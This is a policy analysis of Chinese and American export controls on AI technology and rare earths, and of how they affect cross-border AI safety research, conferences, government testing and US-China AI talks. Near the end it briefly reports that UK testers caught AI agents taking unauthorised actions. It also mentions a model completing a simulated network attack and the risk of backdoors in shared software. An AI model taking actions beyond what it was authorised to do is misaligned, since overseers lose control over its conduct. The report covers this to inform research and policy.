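On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. Wallstreetcn's *两部门* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation. The proposed bans cover AI-driven generation of malicious code, large models trained on China's "core data", and high-performance agents used mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. AI-assisted discovery of software weaknesses would need a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the licence requirement would also cover the design of some advanced AI chips, which stack or closely join several pieces of silicon.

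The ban on agents depends on their use, so it would probably not cover a product like Manus, which customers use for ordinary office work. The ban on models depends on the training data, so it would apply to a model trained on core data even if customers used it only to write advertisements. It is less clear whether the entries on hacking would cover general-purpose models.

The ministry gave unusually clear answers about how foreigners might use a restricted model. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country:

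- **Answers over the internet:** A foreign customer could use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence.
- **A copy on foreign servers:** The developer would need a licence, but could get one automatically in lower-risk cases, such as putting the model on its own cloud abroad.
- **Published weights:** Technology already in the public domain would be outside the controls. A company that wanted to publish restricted technology could also use the automatic procedure.

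Under these rules, a Canadian student could keep asking a restricted Chinese model about tax forms. The American letter of June 2026 required a licence for the same use of Anthropic's models. China's draft is therefore narrower than the letter on access to models, though the ministry's answer about internet access did not cover the models it proposes to ban.

The draft also seems milder than some earlier ideas. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes discussions about stopping foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. The draft instead offers automatic licences to companies that have their chips made abroad. A ban would have badly hurt Chinese chip designers, who have limited access to advanced factories at home.

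Companies already have to comply with part of the plan. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires them to register exports of any of the 40 technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect. They must also register if a foreign organisation takes ownership of the technology or gains actual control of its owner, as happened when Meta bought Manus. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

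### Rare earths and foreign-made goods

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and manufacturers use some of them in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90 per cent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* lists them as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covers many alloys, compounds and magnet materials that contain them.

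On 9 October, MOFCOM extended the controls to five more metals, some processing equipment and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad, in a notice published in English by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to send certain products from one foreign country to another if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. The products were magnets, parts containing those magnets, and sputtering targets, the blocks of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films.

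A separate test covered listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* gives no minimum share for this test.

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $500 motor for moving silicon wafers around a chip factory. Its magnets weigh 200 grams, of which 3 per cent, or 6 grams, is Chinese dysprosium. If dysprosium costs $300 a kilogram, the motor contains $1.80 worth, or 0.36 per cent of its price, so the company would need Beijing's permission to sell it to a factory in South Korea. The neodymium, which makes up much more of the magnets, does not count because it is not a listed metal.

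The rule would have been more likely to cover small parts than large machines. A $1 million machine with 50 of these motors contains $90 of dysprosium, or 0.009 per cent of its value, well below the limit. The general American limit for foreign goods, 25 per cent, is 250 times China's, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because rare earths usually account for a tiny part of a product's price. A limit of 25 per cent would have covered almost no finished parts.

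The result of the Japanese company's application would depend on the customer:

| Customer or use | Treatment under the October 2025 notice |
|---|---|
| A foreign military user | Refused in principle |
| A company on China's control lists, or a subsidiary it owns by half or more | Refused in principle |
| Logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with at least 256 layers | Case-by-case review |
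| Research on AI with potential military uses | Case-by-case review |
| Emergency medicine or disaster relief | No licence, but the exporter must notify MOFCOM |

The AI category has no technical threshold. Almost any general-purpose model has potential military uses, so officials could review parts for nearly every AI laboratory, or only for those that work with armed forces. The notice also makes refusal the default for goods that could improve "potential military capabilities", without explaining how that differs from AI with potential military uses. Suppliers would have learned how broadly the control applied only from individual decisions.

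### The trade truce

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, and in November China suspended the October measures for a year. The rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December and had not yet taken effect, but the notice's rules for Chinese-made items moving between foreign countries had applied since 9 October.

When the two presidents met again in Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the governments would extend their truce by only two months. American officials complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short, and the extension left technology restrictions for the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). MOFCOM put China's side of the extension into effect on 9 November with a short statement, according to AsiaOne's *China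 extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

In early December 2026 the October controls were therefore suspended until 10 January 2027. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, lists 11 January as their new start date. The licence requirement for the original seven metals has stayed in force throughout. China has also suspended a separate restriction on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

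### Security, imitation and leverage

MOFCOM gave a security reason for the October controls: it had found that foreign organisations were passing Chinese rare earths, directly or after processing, to military users, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The ministry also called the controls limited in scope, in remarks that SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025) translates. Concern about diversion explains why officials would refuse military customers, but it explains less well why 14-nanometre chips face special review, since many of them go into ordinary civilian products.

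Outside lawyers noticed that the measures closely followed American law. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* reports that the notice became known as China's version of the foreign direct product rule. The 0.1 per cent test resembles the American test of US content, and China's treatment of subsidiaries resembles the ownership rule that BIS had issued less than two weeks earlier. The 14-nanometre limit is also close to the one in the American chip rule of October 2022. China's security concern may still have been real, since a government with a diversion problem might well copy another country's solution.

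The suspension is better evidence that Beijing also wanted leverage. If foreign companies were supplying Chinese rare earths to arms makers in October 2025, the trade deal in November did nothing to stop them. Global Rift describes the two-month extension as a reminder of "who holds the switch". But China kept some safeguards, since exporters of the original seven metals still need licences. The United States similarly suspended its ownership rule as part of the truce but kept most of its chip controls.

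China restricted more users despite the truce. In June 2026 MOFCOM added 10 American and 20 Japanese organisations to its Export Control List, which bars Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use items, and put another 20 Japanese organisations on a watch list, according to CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026).

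## AI safety research across borders

China and the United States aim their controls at chips, models, minerals and companies. Neither government set out to restrict research on AI safety, the work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. But safety researchers need the same chips and models as other developers, present papers at the same conferences and often work with foreign colleagues. Controls meant for other purposes can therefore block their work too.

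### Why safety research is exposed

A method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and better at following instructions, which is as useful to an army as to a company. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI therefore has some reason to withhold safety methods.

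Tests for dangerous capabilities can also reveal sensitive knowledge. To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers have to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like. They also look for ways to get the model's best performance. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some commercial models now have that instruction built in.

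American export law does not cover research intended for publication, which protects most academic safety work. The protection is weakest for the most sensitive tests of AI models. A team that publishes a test for biased answers can share it with colleagues in Beijing without a licence. If the team keeps a test of weapons knowledge secret so that nobody can use it as a manual, it may need a licence to share it with them. Publishing the test could remove the need for a licence, but it would also spread the dangerous knowledge.

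### Which research could rivals share?

Universities and governments usually tell researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to consult the Commerce Control List. These checks identify risky partners and items better than risky projects. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look at the projects themselves and describe four risks:

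- **Advancing AI everywhere:** Joint work could make the most advanced models more capable, including in harmful ways.
- **Helping the rival catch up:** The rival could gain more from the results, or from its access to people and equipment, than the country that is ahead.
- **Exposing other secrets:** A study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks may require describing those networks to the rival.
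- **Giving the rival a chance to do harm:** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

The table summarises how they apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | What the partners would share | Where the risk is low | Where the risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about a model or data centre | Confirming a claim rarely makes a model more capable | Inspectors could learn about chips and security systems, and a partner could build in a way to cheat |
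| Protocols | Written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident | The partners mostly write down what both already know | A country could steer a standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Computers and research software | General testing software reveals little about national systems | A partner could use the computers for harmful work or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how they behave | Tests for false or biased answers need no secrets | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could improve a rival's models, and tests of hacking could expose secrets |

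Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to work on together. Verification is easier because it is limited to checking a claim that somebody has already made. An evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier checks whether the developer's own statement about the data is true. Checking how much computing power a training run used also does not improve the model. The Open Skies Treaty applied the same principle to military secrets by letting members fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

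Protocols suit cross-border cooperation because the partners don't need access to each other's models. Governments could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, or on how a developer should protect its model weights, without revealing how any particular company protects its own.

The paper doesn't advise against cooperation in the other two areas, and parts of them look fairly safe. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that the two governments discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not have them share specialist knowledge of fields such as biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive information.

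These rankings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure leaks from past projects, and they compared the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. An export lawyer might rank the subjects differently. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory want to build a device that reports how much computing power a data centre has used. They would need a licence to send an H100 to Shanghai for testing, and the American engineers might need another to explain an unpublished chip design. A joint test for biased answers might need no licence. Verification may therefore be among the politically safest subjects but also the one that chip controls restrict most directly. Some researchers have proposed a device that works without knowledge of the chip's design, which could help the laboratories avoid some of these restrictions.

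Rivals have shared safety technology even when export controls were stricter than today's. In the early 1960s, while CoCom was restricting computer sales to the Soviet bloc, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough for American officials to explain without giving away how the weapons worked. An AI safety method closely tied to a model's capabilities would be harder to share this way.

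### What the co-authorship figures cover

American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and Bucknall and colleagues find the same pattern in AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-authored safety papers with Americans, and it stayed ahead in every later year the study covers. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author.

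The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they end at about the time of the first big chip rule, in October 2022. They indicate that cooperation survived the trade war that began in 2018 and the early American restrictions on Huawei, but they cannot show whether the chip controls reduced it.

Even a later fall in joint US-Chinese papers would be hard to attribute to the controls, since visa rules, pressure from the Chinese government or the growth of Chinese laboratories could also cause one. Isolating the effect of the controls would require comparing fields that depend heavily on restricted chips with fields that don't. Without such a study, the best evidence comes from individual episodes in which a control, or the fear of one, interrupted research.

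### NeurIPS uses the wrong list

NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, received more than 21,500 papers in 2025. On 23 March 2026 its organisers published a handbook for that year's meeting in Sydney. The handbook barred papers from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a Treasury search tool so authors could check whether they were affected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS had to apply.

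The foundation that runs the conference is based in California, so it must obey American sanctions wherever the conference meets. It had to use the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Americans may not provide services to anyone on that list, and NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. The search tool also finds organisations under lighter restrictions, such as Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy. Those restrictions do not stop an American from reviewing the companies' research.

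The China Association for Science and Technology, a large federation of technology professionals, reacted quickly. It announced that it would stop taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and would support other conferences instead, Baptista reported for Reuters. The association accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). Protests also came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, and other researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States.

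On 27 March NeurIPS apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and limited the ban to Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. The broad rule had lasted four days, and neither Baptista nor The Transmitter mentions a paper that NeurIPS rejected because of it. The main documented effects were a brief boycott and a loss of trust.

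The narrower rule still excludes some researchers. Tang reports that about 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN list, though many presumably do no AI research. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, thought the organisers should at least have told authors whether they had asked the Treasury for exemptions.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional society, had made a similar mistake in 2019. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List that May, the IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from editorial boards. The listing restricted exports to Huawei but did not forbid its engineers from reviewing papers intended for publication, and the IEEE lifted its restriction in early June after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

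The IEEE and NeurIPS misapplied different laws. The IEEE was dealing with export controls, which don't cover published research, while NeurIPS was dealing with financial sanctions, which can forbid a service whatever the paper is about. In an earlier dispute over sanctions, the Treasury in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. The reversal allowed IEEE journals to keep reviewing and editing those papers.

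In both 2019 and 2026, a private organisation applied a control more widely than the government required. This is a predictable response to complicated rules, because an organisation can face heavy penalties for breaking sanctions law but is rarely penalised for wrongly turning away a reviewer or a paper. China could push back because the conference and the journals depend on its many researchers. A smaller country whose scientists faced the same mistake might have waited much longer for a correction.

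### Foreign staff and foreign testers

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted researchers more directly. The foreign users who needed a licence included citizens of allied countries and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

Officials wanted Anthropic to repair Fable 5's safeguards, but the order barred the company's foreign staff from using the model without a licence while their colleagues worked on the repair. On 26 June the commerce secretary let the foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The order may therefore have slowed the work it was meant to bring about for the first two weeks. Anthropic has not said how many of its safety researchers were affected.

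Outside testers faced the same requirement. The order classed a British official checking Fable 5 for dangerous abilities as a foreign person, just as it did a hacker in Moscow. The British government had reviewed the model before its release, but it could not lawfully continue that work without a licence.

Britain asked the White House for an exemption but at first made no progress, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, complained that a decision "taken in another country" had cut off everyone in Britain. He used the episode to argue for developing AI at home, for which the government had already created a £500 million fund.

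Some analysts expected the damage to outlast the order. Chatham House argued that the administration's abrupt policy changes weakened global safety efforts at a crucial time. RUSI warned that the order might be the start of a wider tendency to treat AI development as a security matter. These forecasts are hard to test because the order lasted 18 days. The loss of access is well documented, but nobody seems to have counted the tests or papers it delayed.

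Officials could have protected safety research while keeping the order. The commerce secretary later exempted listed American organisations, and that exemption could have come on the first day and included the British testing institute and a few university groups. This would have added some risk of leaks, but these testers had less reason than most users to misuse the model, and some had already examined it.

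### Britain's testers and Mythos 5.1

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government, often before companies release them. It has no general right to see an American model early, so it depends on the developer's agreement.

Anthropic had been one of the institute's closest partners. In September 2025 the company disclosed that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, including versions never released to the public, and internal security information. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company changed its defences in response to the researchers' findings. In April 2026 the institute evaluated an early version of Mythos and reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

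Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had given early access to similar American organisations but not to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing one of its models before release.

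British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Some thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company did not publicly explain why it skipped the tests. eWeek reports that only selected American organisations could use the model at first, because of its sensitive abilities. Anthropic may simply have applied that limit to testers too.

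No export order is known to have required the decision. The June order had ended two months earlier, and ITPro mentions it only as background. If the officials' suspicion was right, the order had a lasting effect, because it made a company recently threatened with criminal charges more cautious than the law required. The NeurIPS organisers behaved similarly. But the evidence for the order's lasting effect is a suspicion that a newspaper attributed to officials, so the Mythos 5.1 decision is not a proven effect of export controls.

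Other evidence points against a general retreat. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, a week before the dispute became public. It later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

The known loss is therefore early access to one model. This loss matters because a developer can change a model's safeguards more easily before release than afterwards. In August 2026 the institute's testers had caught both OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, the kind of problem a developer would want to hear about early.

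Companies also withhold models from researchers for their own reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic kept the first Mythos model from the public and shared it through Project Glasswing, which later included 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of them was Chinese, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access before the June order was issued.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

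Governments can also exchange safety information directly. The table lists the main US-China meetings and the state of the chip controls at the time of each.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Little progress | The stricter test of October 2023 was in force |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December |
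| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments would begin an official dialogue | The United States had begun to allow some H200 sales |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | The presidents left technology restrictions for later talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | The remote-access rule took effect the same day |

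The United States sent technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted the export controls lifted. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. Even so, in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months before this (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

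The US-China statement on keeping humans in control had less force than a treaty. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought human control was wise, and they mainly negotiated when and how to say so.

Talks resumed after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. China's ambassador to Washington spoke more broadly of the need to "check brakes before setting off". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports both remarks, along with Bessent's hope that talks would start within four to eight weeks. Progress was slower, and in September China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues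 on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI during trade consultations.

Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to create what the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had said in May that such a channel might help because a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) cautions that the governments had not specified which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit had produced no major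 breakthrough.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer had recommended the same subject in May. Trump was less enthusiastic about new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The 2024 statement had covered only nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on Bessent's television interview and mentions neither a session of the new dialogue nor any exchange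 of testing methods. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for U.S.-China coordination on safety.

### Do chip controls spoil the talks?

The Geneva talks are the clearest evidence that export controls can draw attention away from AI safety. If China's officials came mainly to discuss the controls, safety received less attention than the Americans had intended. Fudan University researchers expected safety to lose attention again after the May summit, because the governments' trade negotiators had taken over coordinating AI talks. Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

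The meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen is evidence that technology controls don't always prevent agreement on AI. The Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule three days before the presidents met, and they still reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting despite the dispute over chips, but analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) expected the new restrictions to test the relationship.

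The controls have evidently not stopped the two presidents from agreeing on general principles. But agreeing required little of either side, and neither had to reveal anything. Exchanging test results or building verification tools would require more trust and perhaps some controlled technology. The new dialogue has barely begun, so it is too early to tell whether the controls will obstruct that harder work.

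The controls may also make cooperation harder in the long run by pushing the two countries towards separate technology. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) predict that more restrictions will only encourage Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 as companies tried to build their own chips and software. If the two countries' technology did separate, a device for verifying computing power would have to work on two families of chips, and each government would need to trust its readings from the other's hardware.

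### Do they give Washington leverage?

Another view is that controls help bring China into negotiations because the United States can offer to ease them. Events in 2026 are at least consistent with this view. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the United States easing some chip controls while the two governments set up new bodies to manage risks from technology.

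None of the conditions for H200 sales required Chinese companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Trade bargaining explains the relaxation of export controls better than a safety deal does.

The danger itself probably did more to restart the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point was Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. China had also become more interested in extreme risks. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to Anthropic's. Some Chinese commentators said instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

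Chris McGuire, the former White House official who wants tighter controls, thinks that even much stricter ones would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". That is a weaker claim than the leverage argument requires. He also hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities, which might require more leverage than the controls have so far provided.

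### Keeping chips and safety apart

MacCarthy and Schonander advise leaving export controls out of the safety talks, and McGuire agrees. Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax controls in return for Chinese promises. MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government tells the other how it tests models and reduces risks but does not wait for the other to act.

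Keeping safety measures out of the bargaining has a practical advantage, because each side would otherwise have a reason to delay a useful measure until the other offered something in return. A government that tests its models for its own protection will probably keep doing so when a trade deal collapses. MacCarthy and Schonander apply the rule to the American side too, and do not want its officials to use the safety talks to limit the abilities of Chinese models or to press China to abandon its open ones.

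China may not accept a separation between safety research and chip controls, and the American government isn't organised to maintain one. Bessent represents the United States in the AI dialogue while also negotiating trade with Beijing, and his department helped write the November chip rule. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to ask him about chips when he proposes exchanging testing methods.

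Some safety research would be easier to keep separate from export controls. Officials can agree on the definition of an AI incident, or compare ways of organising a red team, without transferring any controlled items. But researchers who want to test a verification device on advanced chips in both countries will need export licensing officials to take part.
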